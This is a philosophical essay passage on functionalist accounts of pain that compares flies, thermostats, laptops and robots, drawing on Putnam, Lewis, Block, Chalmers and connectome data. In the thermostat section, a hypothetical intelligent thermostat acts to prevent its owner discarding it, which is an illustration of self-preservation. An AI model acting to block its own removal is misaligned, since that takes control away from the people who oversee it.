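Researchers disagree about whether any behaviour of a language model could count as evidence of sentience. The Ethics Blog (2025) argues that because these systems learn from human data to reflect human traits, their functional and behavioural markers provide no evidence of experience. Birch is slightly less strict. He imagines asking a model for a soldering iron advertisement and getting a complaint that it is anxious and miserable and wants to discuss its own sentience. If this happened whatever the prompt, he would count it as weak evidence, but he would still suspect a hidden instruction or a goal such as keeping users engaged. A bee that avoids a hot feeder has not learned from human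 descriptions of pain, so its simpler behaviour can be better evidence than anything a language model writes.

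## Which causal role counts as pain

The gaming problem is about evidence, so it gives no reason to doubt the constitutive claim that pain consists in being in a state with a certain causal role. If that claim is true, a robot with such a state is in pain even if its engineers installed the state on purpose, just as an artificial heart really pumps blood even though someone designed it to. Which systems can be in pain then depends on what the role is, and a small change in its description can include a laptop or exclude a fish.

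### Pain as a functional state

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role between inputs, other internal states and behaviour. In *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967), Putnam proposed it as a scientific hypothesis to rival the theory that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. The brain-state theory requires a single physical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and in no creature that cannot feel pain. Putnam thought it much more likely that such different animals share a functional organisation.

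Putnam described that organisation with a machine table, which gives the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of internal state and sensory input. The table doesn't specify what the internal states are made of. He suggested that the table for a creature capable of pain must include something like a preference function, which ranks outcomes, and a way of learning from experience. The creature also needs "pain sensors" that normally signal bodily damage or dangerous temperatures and pressures, and it must rank these signals very low in its preferences.

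This already excludes the throttling laptop, which has a sensor for dangerous temperatures but does not learn. A fly seems to qualify, since it has nociceptors, learns from harm and will risk harm for food. Putnam took it as certain that octopuses feel pain, and when he asked whether an organism needs a brain to feel pain, he added that "perhaps some ganglia will do".

Two of Putnam's other conditions work less well. The first is that a creature is in pain when, and only when, its pain sensors send the relevant signals. This cannot be right, because a soldier may feel a wound only after the battle. The second is that a creature capable of pain must not divide into parts that each have the right organisation. Putnam included this condition so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single sufferer. But a cockroach's leg can learn to avoid shocks with only one ganglion attached. If sensors,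 learning and a low-ranked input are enough for the right organisation, the condition might count the leg as capable of pain but not the whole cockroach. Putnam could require a richer organisation than a ganglion has, but he did not describe one, and he admitted that his hypothesis was vague.

The philosopher David Lewis defined a mental state as whatever state plays a certain causal role, meaning that it has the right causal connections to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. He looked to common sense for the role of pain. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), he imagined a Martian in whom the inflation of cavities in the feet has the causes and effects of human pain. Lewis counted this inflation as pain because it plays the same role. He also imagined a madman who has the same brain state as other people in pain, but whose state is caused by moderate exercise and turns his mind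 to mathematics. To count both as being in pain, Lewis proposed roughly that a creature is in pain when it is in the state that plays the pain role in typical members of its kind.

Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, objects that Lewis's criteria fail for a Martian who is also mad. This problem doesn't arise for an ordinary fly, because one only has to find out which state, if any, plays the pain role in flies generally. Whether any state does depends on how much the role includes, and Lewis's rule about kinds doesn't help determine this.

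Lewis (1983) argued in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* that being pain and feeling painful are the same thing, so a theory of what makes a state pain is also a theory of how it feels. This was his answer to the objection, which some readers will share, that defining pain by its causal role leaves out the feeling of pain.

### Writing out the role

Functionalists want to define pain without using other mental words, since a definition that mentioned worry or desire would need a definition of those too. Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), illustrates the usual method with a toy theory. Skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Replacing the two mental words with variables gives a definition:

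*x* is in pain if and only if there are two states, *F*₁ and *F*₂, such that

- skin damage causes *F*₁;
- *F*₁ causes *x* to say "ouch" and also causes *F*₂;
- *F*₂ causes *x*'s brow to wrinkle; and
- *x* is in *F*₁.

The link between *F*₁ and *F*₂ separates functionalism from behaviourism, which refers only to stimuli and responses. Two systems could behave the same way but differ in whether they have these internal states.

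Block points out that it would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two states connected in this way, and that the machine would not be in pain. A functionalist can reply that the toy theory is much too short. A fuller version might describe pain as a state that

1. bodily damage typically causes;
2. typically makes the creature withdraw and protect the damaged part;
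3. competes with hunger, fear and other needs for control of what the creature does;
4. teaches the creature to avoid whatever came before the damage; and
5. makes the creature want the state to end.

"Hunger", "fear" and "want" would each become a variable with its own causes and effects. The method doesn't determine how many such variables to include.

### Three levels of description

The coarsest description of pain's causal role is a state that harm causes and that leads to a response reducing the harm. An overheating laptop has such a state. A room thermostat does too, if any departure from the target temperature counts as harm, although a cold room doesn't damage the thermostat.

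A moderately detailed description of pain's causal role adds learning, trade-offs with other needs, and changes in motivation that outlast the stimulus. Flies and bees meet at least most of these criteria. A robot that combined the abilities of existing machines would too, but a laptop's thermal governor would not.

A fine-grained description of pain's causal role would include everything that pain does in an adult human. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, mentions being distracted and wondering whether one is ill. Lewis includes the judgement that one is in pain and the ability to recognise the feeling when it returns. There is no evidence that insects make such judgements, and perhaps fish do not make them either.

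| Description of the role | Thermostat | Throttling laptop | Learning robot | Fly | Fish | Newborn baby | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: detects harm and reduces it | Yes, if a cold room is a harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Middle: adds learning, trade-offs and lasting changes in motivation | No | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine: adds judgements about one's own pain | No | No | No | Probably not | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |

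Babies are a good reason to reject the fine-grained description of pain's causal role, which requires judgements about one's own pain. The IASP's task force avoided a wording that might exclude newborns, and a definition requiring such judgements would exclude them more clearly.

Choosing between the coarse and middle descriptions is harder. Both are true of human pain and differ only in how much of it they include, so a biologist could know every connection in a fly's brain and still not know which description to use. The parity argument works on the coarse description because the fly and the laptop have the same role. It fails for the laptop on the middle description, but a similar argument applies to the learning robot.

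### Too liberal or too narrow

Block calls a theory liberal if it attributes mental states to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies them to things that have them. Functionalists had accused brain-state theorists of chauvinism towards creatures without brains. Block argues that no version of functionalism can avoid both faults.

One way to choose a level is to define the role by people's ordinary beliefs about pain, as Lewis did. This tends to be liberal, because those beliefs include little about internal processes, and a machine could satisfy them with processes quite different from ours. It also doesn't settle the case of insects. The beliefs are mainly about people, and some have exceptions even there, so a sensible version would require a state to fit most of them. A fly's state might fit six out of ten, and common sense doesn't determine whether that is enough.

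The alternative, which Block calls Psychofunctionalism, is to let scientific psychology define the role. This gives a precise answer, but a chauvinist one if the science is human psychology. Block imagines Martians who trade with people, watch their films and argue in their philosophy journals. Psychologists discover that Martian minds work very differently, for instance by relying on memory where human minds rely on computation. Block thinks it would be absurd to conclude that the Martians had never enjoyed the films. By the same reasoning, showing that a fly doesn't process harm as people do is not enough to show that it feels nothing.

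A functionalist could instead wait for a universal psychology that covers every creature with a mind. Other sciences began with a rough, everyday list of cases and looked for laws that held for most of them, and Putnam hoped that psychology would find such laws across species. But the resulting theory may depend on which animals are on the first list. If flies are included, psychologists will look for what flies and people have in common, whereas a list of only mammals and birds might lead to a theory that requires something flies lack. Block concluded that nobody could tell whether a universal psychology was possible, and that even if it was, the mental status of many possible organisms would remain indeterminate. Insects may be an actual example of such organisms.

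The same difficulty arises in describing inputs and outputs. If the input has to be tissue damage, no laptop can be in pain, because it has no tissue. If the output has to be movement away from the harm, throttling doesn't count, but neither does anything a paralysed person can do. Block argues that if any inputs and outputs will do, provided they have the right pattern, a rich enough person could manipulate Bolivia's economy until its credits and debits had the same functional organisation as a mind. He takes it as given that the economy would still have no mental states.

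Block presents the liberalism charge as a burden of proof rather than a refutation. He has also argued that even the most detailed functional description might leave out experience altogether. The liberalism charge does not depend on that claim, because someone who is sure that function is enough for pain still has to decide which function.

### A thermostat with additions

Perhaps a natural boundary would appear if one started with a very simple system and improved it gradually. The computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen treats suffering as a kind of error signal, which arises when a system fails to reach a goal or gets less reward than it expected. He applies this idea to an imaginary thermostat that looks ahead.

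An ordinary thermostat set to 20 °C turns on the heating when it measures 17 °C. The three-degree difference is an error, but it does not involve disappointment in any sense, because the thermostat has no expectations.

The next version of the thermostat makes predictions. It receives a weather forecast and loses one point per hour for every degree the room is below target. Early in the evening, it predicts a loss of 4 points overnight. The forecast then changes to a hard frost that the boiler cannot cope with, and the predicted loss rises to 10 while the room is still at 20 °C. Hyvärinen suggests several ways this could immediately produce an error signal. The system might compare its old and new predictions, penalise itself for losing control, or simulate the cold night and trigger the same signal as a real one. It would then be responding to harm that has not happened yet. But this resembles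 dread more than pain, and a burn hurts even without warning, so prediction is a poor candidate for what makes a state painful.

Suppose the thermostat also learns, using the difference between the points it expected and the points it got to adjust its own settings. Dopamine neurons do a similar job in the fly. After several cold nights that began with an open kitchen window, the thermostat starts heating as soon as the window opens. It now ranks outcomes and learns, and if cold counts as a danger, it also has the kind of sensor that Putnam required. Learning is the most promising place to draw a line, because a system that changes its own responses differs in kind from one that always follows the same rule. But that difference may not be what separates feeling something from feeling nothing. The isolated cockroach ganglion also learns, and a burn would still hurt a person who learned nothing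 from it.

Next, suppose the thermostat also evaluates its own performance. It records how often it keeps the house warm and compares this with a target of nine nights in ten. If it succeeds on only three nights in ten over a month, the shortfall produces a second error signal. This signal could last for weeks and make the thermostat switch strategies or stop heating the house. The thermostat would then have a lasting state that is about itself and affects much of what it does, which is a little like low mood. But the second loop, like the original thermostat, measures a quantity, compares it with a target and responds to the difference. If the first loop feels nothing, it is hard to see why a second loop that monitors it would.

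Finally, suppose that the owner throws away thermostats that fail. A programmer could add a large penalty whenever this seems likely. A sufficiently intelligent thermostat might also work out that it cannot keep the house warm once it is thrown away, and act to prevent its removal. Either way, it has something like a stake in its own survival. The programmed version just has one more penalty in its list, and a laptop already shuts itself down before heat destroys it. The self-taught version is more impressive, since nobody gave it the aim of surviving, but it still values its survival only as a means to a warm house. Drawing the line for pain here would also exclude too much. Flies avoid things that would kill them, but nothing suggests that they foresee their own deaths, and babies do not foresee theirs either. Hyvärinen leaves open whether such mechanisms amount to what people call fear.

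So each addition changes what the thermostat can do, but none is clearly the point at which pain begins. That would matter less if experience came in degrees, because the additions could then lead gradually to pain. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) lists sharp edges among ten features that experience might necessarily have. If experience does have sharp edges, one of the small changes must take the thermostat from no experience to some. Another listed feature is that experiences can always interact flexibly with the rest of the mind and never occur merely as part of a simple reflex. If that feature is essential, at least the ordinary thermostat has no experience. Schwitzgebel argues that neither introspection nor analysis of the concept can establish which of the ten features are essential.

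### What pain does after an injury

Pain makes people rest and guard an injury, which people with congenital analgesia do not do. The thermostat's additions leave out this part of pain's function. Ben Seymour, Robyn Crook and Zhe Sage Chen (2023) explain it using control theory, the mathematics of feedback systems. They propose that after an injury the brain continually estimates how injured the body is from many signals, and that this estimate changes the animal's motivation and sensitivity so that it rests and protects itself until it has recovered.

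This is more than a reflex, because the animal cannot measure its state of injury as directly as a laptop measures temperature. It also creates a problem, since protecting an injury can hide the evidence that it has healed. Suppose, for illustration, that an animal's brain gives a 90 per cent probability to its foot still being injured. A step on an injured foot is free of pain signals 30 per cent of the time, and a step on a healed foot always is. After one such step, the probability falls to

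(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.27 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.73.

After two it is about 0.45, and after three about 0.20. For an animal that never puts weight on the foot, it stays at 0.90, however well the foot has healed. Seymour, Crook and Chen suggest that this lack of information may help explain why some people's pain becomes chronic.

Their account supports the middle description of pain's role. It explains why pain should last, alter an animal's priorities and compete with other needs, so the choice of those features seems less arbitrary. On present evidence, insects fit that description only in part. The known cause of flies' lasting sensitivity after losing a leg is in the nerve cord, and nobody has shown that the fly's brain keeps an estimate of its injuries.

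Machines could also have a lasting protective state based on an inference about damage. A phone can estimate how worn its battery is from indirect signs and limit its own speed until someone replaces the battery, but few people would call this pain. An animal's estimate of damage affects far more of its behaviour, so a functionalist could require effects that wide. The control problem explains why such a state is useful, but not why a system that solves the problem must feel anything.

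### Whether a rock runs the same program

All of this assumes that a system either has a given organisation or lacks it. Putnam came to doubt this, and in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) he argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. It would follow that rocks are in pain if pain consists in running the right automaton.

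Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* His example uses an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside radiation and gravity keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If its states in the seven successive minutes are *s*₁ to *s*₇, we can let "A" mean *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and "B" mean *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton requires. Labelling the states differently would match the rock to a different automaton.

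Chalmers replies that the causal structure has to hold counterfactually, so passing through the right sequence once is not enough. Whenever the system is in state A, however it got there, it must go on to B. It must also have physical states that correspond to the unused parts of the table, and these must lead to the right results if they ever occur. If someone had warmed the rock at 12:03, it would have entered a state with no label, and nothing guarantees that it would have kept alternating.

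Chalmers accepts that this requirement is not strict enough. A system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever one sets it can implement any automaton that has no inputs. Adding inputs makes the task harder, because the system must be able to respond correctly even to inputs it never receives. But a machine that always outputs zero, if it also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, still formally implements one that works out whether each input is a prime number and then outputs zero anyway. Chalmers therefore requires the internal states to have separate parts that can vary independently and affect one another in the way the program specifies. Very few physical systems have the structure needed for a complex program.

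Bishop (2009), in *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain*, makes a more modest version of the argument. He imagines a robot whose program makes it feel pain, with everything it senses for one minute fixed. The program then follows a single path through its states, and a rock's states can stand for that path as they did for the automaton. Bishop argues that if the robot feels pain during that minute, so does the rock. He thinks it more reasonable to conclude that computers cannot feel.

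The obvious answer is that the robot, unlike the rock, could have responded to other inputs. Bishop had already replied to this in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002). He argues that if we removed, one at a time, every branch of the program that the robot will not use during the minute, its experience should not change, because those branches were doing nothing. Ron Chrisley objected that each removal also removes a test the computer would have carried out, so the physical activity does change. Bishop answers with four robots that each have a red card in front of their sensor. One works normally, one has a red light shining permanently on its sensor, one has a sensor stuck on red, and one has a memory location that always holds the value for red. All four run the same code, so he thinks that if one experiences red, they all do. In the last robot, the software that translates the code into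 machine instructions might even leave out the test, and it would be strange if this affected what the robot felt.

This is a difficulty for the view that running a program is enough for experience. It is puzzling that something a system would have done, but didn't, should affect how it feels now. A functionalist can still reply that having the same code isn't enough to give the four robots the same organisation. The robots with the stuck sensor and the stuck memory no longer respond to colour, and a state's role includes whether it responds to its usual cause.

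Bishop also argues that what a device computes depends on the observer. A certain logic gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true", and OR if 5 volts means "false". But relabelling the voltages doesn't alter what causes what inside the gate, and functionalism about pain concerns causes. Shagrir raises a harder problem for Chalmers in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*. One system can implement several automata at once, and if each of them is enough for a mind, one body might have more than one mind.

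Chalmers's requirement excludes the rock because the rock only appears to have the right organisation under labels chosen after the event. It does not exclude the thermostat, which really would turn the heating on if the room were colder and off if it were warmer. The same is true of the laptop and its throttling. Chalmers has suggested that a thermostat might have a very simple kind of experience. Showing that a system really has a causal role does not show that the role is pain, so a functionalist who wants to exclude the thermostat still has to defend a more demanding description of pain's causal role.

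## Whether size and complexity settle the matter

Many people would say, without describing pain's causal role, that a thermostat is far too simple to feel anything, and some would say the same of a fly. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) quotes Alun Anderson, who spent ten years studying insect sensation, on scientists who think that a bee with "only a million neurones" must be a set of instinctive reactions and simple switches. Anderson himself believes that cockroaches are conscious, though not in anything like the way people are.

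"Too small or too simple" can mean that a system has too few parts, that it does too little processing, or that its parts are too poorly connected to combine information about harm with everything else the system is doing. These claims need separate treatment because insects and computers rank differently on each measure. To exclude flies on any of these grounds, one only has to show that pain requires some minimum that flies fall below, not that everything above the minimum feels pain.

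### Counting neurons and transistors

The isolated cockroach ganglion that learned to keep a leg away from shocks has about 1,000 neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons in the whole brain of one adult female fruit fly, reconstructed from electron microscope images. That is well above the 100,000 that Adamo used. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* gives the same number for the latest version of the data. A honey bee has about a million neurons, and Adamo notes that its mushroom bodies alone can have 170,000. The usual estimate for humans, from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, is 86 billion. For comparison, Apple says its M4 chip, introduced in 2024 and used in laptops, has 28 billion transistors.

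| System | Number of parts | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cockroach ganglion | About 1,000 neurons | One cluster in the nerve cord |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 neurons | The brain, without the nerve cord |
| Honey bee | About 1 million neurons | The brain |
| Laptop chip (Apple M4) | 28 billion transistors | The chip, without the separate memory chips |
| Human | About 86 billion neurons | The brain |

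If a transistor counts the same as a neuron, the laptop without its memory has about 200,000 times as many parts as the fly and a third as many as a person. Adding 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory adds about 137 billion transistors, one for each stored bit, which would give the laptop more parts than the person even when it is switched off.

A transistor in a digital chip is a switch that is on or off, and it usually connects to only a few others. A neuron combines signals from many cells over time, and experience can change the strength of its connections. The typical neuron in the fly's brain receives signals from 11 others and sends them to 13, counting only connections of at least five synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another). The best-connected neuron sends signals to 6,399. Dorkenwald and colleagues add that some large fly neurons have compartments that work somewhat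 independently, so even the neuron may not be the right unit for comparison.

One could try to convert transistors to neurons by estimating how many transistors it takes to do the work of one neuron. At 1,000 transistors per neuron, the M4 would have the equivalent of 28 million neurons, far more than a bee. At a million per neuron, it would have 28,000, far fewer than a fly. It would match the fly at about 200,000 transistors per neuron. There is no agreed conversion rate, because the rate depends on how much of what a neuron does the transistors have to reproduce, which is another case of the level-of-description problem.

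Comparing neurons only with neurons avoids the conversion, but the totals still mix very different kinds of cell. In the fly, 77,536 neurons lie entirely within the visual parts of the brain, and only 32,388 lie entirely within the central brain, which contains the mushroom bodies and central complex. Numbers also vary between individuals. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* reports that the most common type of cell in the mushroom body was almost twice as numerous in this fly as in another that researchers had mapped, but that gives little reason to think that one fly felt more than the other. In humans, about four-fifths of all neurons are in the cerebellum, yet the few people born without one are conscious. Which neurons an animal has and what they do evidently matter more than how many it has.

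Sceptics about computers rarely appeal to size. In a separate essay about laptops, Tomasik (2014) quotes the philosopher Raymond Tallis, who regards a supercomputer as no more conscious than a pocket calculator. If Tallis is right, adding parts to a calculator does not bring it any closer to feeling, so a shortage of parts is not why it lacks feeling. A minimum number of neurons might still exclude flies, but someone who also wants to exclude laptops needs another argument for them.

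### Counting operations

The amount of processing looks like a better measure than the number of parts, since a laptop that is off does none. A running laptop still scores higher than a fly. The fly's wiring diagram contains 54.5 million synapses. If each passed on ten signals a second (an invented figure), the brain would handle 545 million signals a second. One core of a laptop's processor runs through three or four billion cycles a second and can usually complete at least one simple instruction in each. Imitating a synapse would take many instructions, so this comparison also depends on how many instructions are counted as equal to one signal.

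Total processing has little to do with pain. A laptop rendering a film does far more processing than an idle one, but almost none of it concerns heat. The power allocator's formula takes roughly ten arithmetic operations each time the governor uses it. Someone could therefore propose counting only the processing that deals with harm, which would rank the laptop near the bottom, where most people expect it to be.

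That proposal also reduces the size attributed to animals. Bodas and colleagues found only about four neurons in the lower fan-shaped body on each side of the fly's brain that respond to shock. The fly uses many other neurons when it weighs a shock against the smell of food, but including them requires deciding which processing contributes to pain and which merely happens at the same time. A theory that let us decide this would already specify which processing matters, so counting operations would add little.

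### What a thermostat lacks

In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers considers whether another kind of complexity could mark the boundary. The philosopher Dan Lloyd had proposed simple artificial neural networks as models of consciousness, including NETtalk, a program that learned to pronounce written English. Chalmers asks why anyone should stop at networks, since a thermostat also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output. Its states represent the room's temperature, much as NETtalk's represent speech sounds.

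Unlike a thermostat, Lloyd's networks store many pieces of information on top of one another in the same units, which Lloyd compared to the way people take in many aspects of a scene at once. Chalmers replies that the simplest experiences may not need such richness. He imagines a creature so damaged that it can perceive only the difference between hot and cold. The creature would still have experiences, and a thermostat registers the same difference.

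Chalmers is partly teasing Lloyd. He says that the reasoning contains either a deep insight or a terrible mistake, and suspects some of both. The insight is that anyone who thinks there is nothing it is like to be a thermostat ought to be able to say what it lacks, and the obvious answers do not work:

- **The ability to report experiences.** Dogs and cats cannot report theirs, but it is reasonable to think they have them.
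- **The ability to think about one's own experiences.** A dog might see without ever reflecting that it is seeing. People also seem to experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about it.
- **Complexity.** Living things are complex because adaptation and reproduction require it. If experience requires complexity, this must likewise be because complexity makes some further function possible, and Chalmers finds it hard to say which one.

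If experience doesn't require language, self-reflection or a rich set of concepts, Chalmers sees no clear reason to accept it in dogs and deny it in mice, flies or simpler systems. The most essential features of human colour vision, for example, seem to be distinguishing colours and making that information available for controlling behaviour, and very simple systems can do something similar. He concludes that it is "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

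The challenge to name the missing feature is fair, but the argument for accepting the possibility as real is weaker, because failing to name a feature doesn't show that nothing is missing. People could tell plants from crystals long before they knew how heredity worked. Chalmers's short list also leaves out the features that make up the middle description of pain, such as learning from harm and weighing it against other needs. Those features have their own difficulties, as the improved thermostat showed, but someone who requires them has given an answer to the challenge.

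Chalmers's argument is about experience, but sentience also requires valence. Even if the thermostat experienced hot and cold, neither would necessarily feel bad. His damaged creature could notice that it was hot without minding.

He also denies that the models fail because they are too simple. A larger network would explain more abilities, but he thinks it wouldn't explain why any of its processing should come with experience. If so, calling a system "too simple" doesn't explain why it feels nothing, because nobody has explained how greater complexity would produce feeling.

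### A marginally sentient laptop

In his essay on laptops, Tomasik defends a stronger conclusion, that present-day computers deserve to be called marginally sentient. He lists about twenty ways in which a personal computer resembles a brain. Both have working memory and long-term memory. Interrupts make the operating system attend to urgent events. A database program can predict how long different ways of answering a query will take and choose the best. The computer monitors its own performance, warns the user when memory is running out and may close programs that have stopped responding. Tomasik even sees Windows Task Manager as a crude version of awareness as one theory describes it.

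He uses "complexity" to mean a variety of functions working together, not a large number of transistors. He therefore considers a 1995 operating system closer to a brain than a 2015 image classifier, even though the classifier used much newer technology.

Tomasik suspects that familiarity makes people overlook all this. An explorer who found a working laptop in the Amazon in 1750 would be astonished by a creature that could do arithmetic. People today know how the parts work, and he thinks this knowledge stops them from seeing a system as possibly sentient. He has a point, since knowing how the neurons in a fly's escape circuit work doesn't prove that the fly feels nothing. But the explorer's astonishment isn't evidence that the laptop feels anything either, since a music box might have impressed the same person.

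Tomasik concedes that computers, though more powerful than insects in many respects, lack insects' pronounced representations of reward and don't learn from reward and punishment unless they are running a program designed for it. He admits that it isn't clear what a computer wants or what would make it suffer, and he accepts that computers don't have thoughts like being bored while waiting for the user. He also grants that animals are more likely than computers to have any component of sentience that science has missed, because they are related to humans and have similar brains.

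To judge how emotional a laptop is, he looks for four features of strong emotions: they quickly switch the brain into a different mode, leave stronger memories than ordinary thoughts do, change the state of the body, and alter future behaviour through reinforcement learning. His example of the first is a laptop suddenly slowing down when its memory fills up, and his example of the second is saving a file. For the third, he suggests a laptop turning on its fan when it gets too hot. He can't think of many common examples of the fourth in an ordinary operating system, or of any basic function that combines all four. He concludes that laptops are less emotional than people but not wholly unemotional.

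These concessions leave little about a laptop that is relevant to pain. If it represents nothing as bad and learns nothing from overheating, then turning on the fan resembles a change in heart rate only because both alter the state of a physical system. Several of his other parallels are equally loose. Saving a file leaves a lasting record, but a strong emotion makes a person remember one event better than another, while the computer stores trivial files as reliably as important ones.

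Tomasik can accept that the resemblance is slight, because his general theory doesn't require a strong one. In *Flavors of Computation*, he treats consciousness as intrinsic to computation, which he defines as any lawful change from input conditions to output conditions. That definition includes every physical process. He argues that every proposed boundary between conscious and unconscious processing is fuzzy. For example, brains broadcast some information widely and keep some local, but other cases fall in between. His theory therefore sets no minimum complexity for consciousness, although he thinks insects matter much more than plants because they are much more complex.

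Tomasik also says that any system has some similarity to almost any concept. This makes the label "marginally sentient" easy to defend but less informative. A candle flame takes in fuel, gives off waste, grows and can start other flames, so it resembles a living thing in several ways. Calling it marginally alive adds nothing to that list. If a laptop is marginally sentient only in this sense, we still don't know whether it feels anything. Tomasik can conclude that it does only by relying on his claim that consciousness simply is computation, which the laptop's many functions do not establish.

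### Connections in the insect brain

Adamo accepts that insects have few neurons, but she thinks it matters more that the relevant parts of their brains are not connected in the right way. A laptop's enormous number of transistors does not answer this objection, and neither would a larger insect brain.

She takes the human brain as her model. The wider network that seems to give rise to pain in humans joins two parallel pathways, one mainly for sensory information about harm and one for emotion. Humans have a great deal of wiring for such exchanges, with the white matter that carries long-distance connections making up 47 per cent of the mass of the cortex.

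In insects, signals of harm reach both the mushroom bodies and the central complex. But Adamo, drawing on work up to 2018, reported no direct connections between the mushroom bodies and the fan-shaped body, which is part of the central complex. The mushroom bodies and the central complex also have few outputs. According to *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection*, just 34 output cells in each half of the fly's brain carry signals from the mushroom body's roughly 2,000 internal cells. In *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018) stimulated some types of neuron while recording from others, and found many inputs to the central complex but only a few output channels.

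Adamo concluded that the mushroom bodies and the central complex work in parallel and don't form an integrated network. She cites a proposal that ants finding their way home switch between landscape memories in the mushroom bodies and sky cues in the central complex. A study of learned helplessness in flies also fits her view. The effect did not seem to spread to other behaviour, whereas in mammals it reduces many kinds of motivated behaviour. If pain requires a state that affects the whole animal, this limited effect is better evidence against pain in flies than their number of neurons.

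She also said that maps of the whole network might change her mind. The two regions were connected indirectly through a poorly understood part of the brain, and she expected the maps to clarify how much the regions shared. Such maps began to appear the following year.

In *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (2020), Li, Lindsey and colleagues used a map of about 22,500 neurons from part of one fly's brain. They identified 34 types of mushroom body output neuron, 14 of which belong to a new class that also receives signals outside the mushroom body's lobes. Twenty-two of the types connect directly to neurons of the fan-shaped body, counting only connections of ten or more synapses. All 34 reached it when Li and colleagues allowed one intermediate neuron and required at least 20 synapses at each step.

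Scaplen, Talay and colleagues (2021), in *Transsynaptic mapping of Drosophila mushroom body output neurons*, used a different method, genetic tracing, and also found that mushroom body outputs converge on the fan-shaped body. So Adamo's claim that there are no direct connections is false, at least for fruit flies.

Adamo's broader claim, that the mushroom body and the central complex are poorly integrated, is harder to test. Most types of fan-shaped body neuron that receive direct connections from the mushroom body get less than 5 per cent of their input from it, although one gets nearly 20 per cent. About 92 per cent of these direct synapses are in the fourth and fifth of the fan-shaped body's nine layers, counting from the bottom, while Hu and colleagues found their shock-sensitive neurons in the lower layers. Connections in the other direction are also sparse. Li and colleagues found no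 central complex neurons that connect directly to the mushroom body's internal cells, but they found a few that connect to its dopamine neurons and one type that makes 451 synapses onto an output neuron. Adamo describes much more extensive exchange in the human pain network.

Information can still be combined, however, when there are few output neurons. About 1,550 neurons receive signals from at least one type of mushroom body output neuron, and nearly 40 per cent of those receive them from two or more types. The figure was only 14 per cent in Li and colleagues' model with random connections, so the outputs converge far more than they would by chance. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* suggests that the pathways into the central complex may let context and internal state influence the behaviour it controls, including decisions about feeding. Hunger and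 the smell of food together had this kind of influence in the experiments with hungry flies at an electrified strip, where they suppressed shock-sensitive neurons in the central complex.

The map of the whole fly brain supports both sides. About 85 per cent of the brain's neurons have all their synapses inside it, so most communication is internal. Dorkenwald and colleagues also simulated how signals spread from each sense, making a neuron more likely to be reached as more of its inputs came from neurons already reached. Signals from any sense could reach almost every neuron in the central brain. Most central neurons were reached early from at least one sense, but those in the central complex were not, which suggests that internal computation dominates there.

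However, being reachable is a weak form of integration. The simulation did not model whether each connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, and a signal that can eventually reach a cell may have no noticeable effect on it. A laptop is also integrated in this weak sense, since pressing a key can affect almost any program it is running.

The anatomical premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, because the regions do have direct connections, though these are mostly small and run mainly one way. Whether they are enough for pain depends on how much integration pain requires, and the evidence about that comes from humans. Adamo herself warns that if the human brain is the standard, other brains will probably fail simply for being different. Her argument is still the best of the three versions, because she identifies a possible role for integration in pain and makes claims that anatomists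 can check, although their findings have so far made it less persuasive than it was in 2019.

### A threshold, a matter of degree, or no fact

Even if researchers agreed on what matters, whether integration or something else, they would still have to explain how a system goes from having too little of it to having enough.

Experience might begin at a sharp threshold of size or complexity. If it does, and a fly is above the threshold, then removing neurons or connections from the fly's brain one at a time would at some point end its experience in a single step, perhaps with hardly any change in behaviour. Some animal in evolutionary history would also have been the first to feel anything, although its parents were almost exactly like it. This is strange but not absurd, since a small difference in mass can also determine whether a lump of uranium is above the critical mass needed to sustain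 a chain reaction. Physicists can explain why uranium has the critical mass it does, but nobody can give a similar explanation for a threshold of experience. Without one, any proposed minimum number of neurons is arbitrary. The psychologist Max Velmans, whose argument Tomasik cites, prefers theories of gradual change for this reason.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Tomasik also quotes, thinks consciousness comes in many degrees and varieties rather than being either present or absent. Adamo also thinks pain is unlikely to be all or nothing, and says that if insects feel anything, the experience probably lacks features such as distress and sadness. Treating consciousness as a matter of degree avoids drawing an arbitrary line and fits the gradual evolution of brains.

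But "degree" can refer to how intense or rich an experience is, or to how far a state counts as an experience at all. Differences of the first kind are compatible with a sharp line between feeling something and feeling nothing, since a mild ache is less intense than a toothache but just as definitely felt. Removing the line requires states that are only partly experiences, and it is hard to say what having one would involve. Without a sharp line, it is also hard to exclude thermostats and plants. Tomasik accepts that result, but many people would take it as a reason to reject the view.

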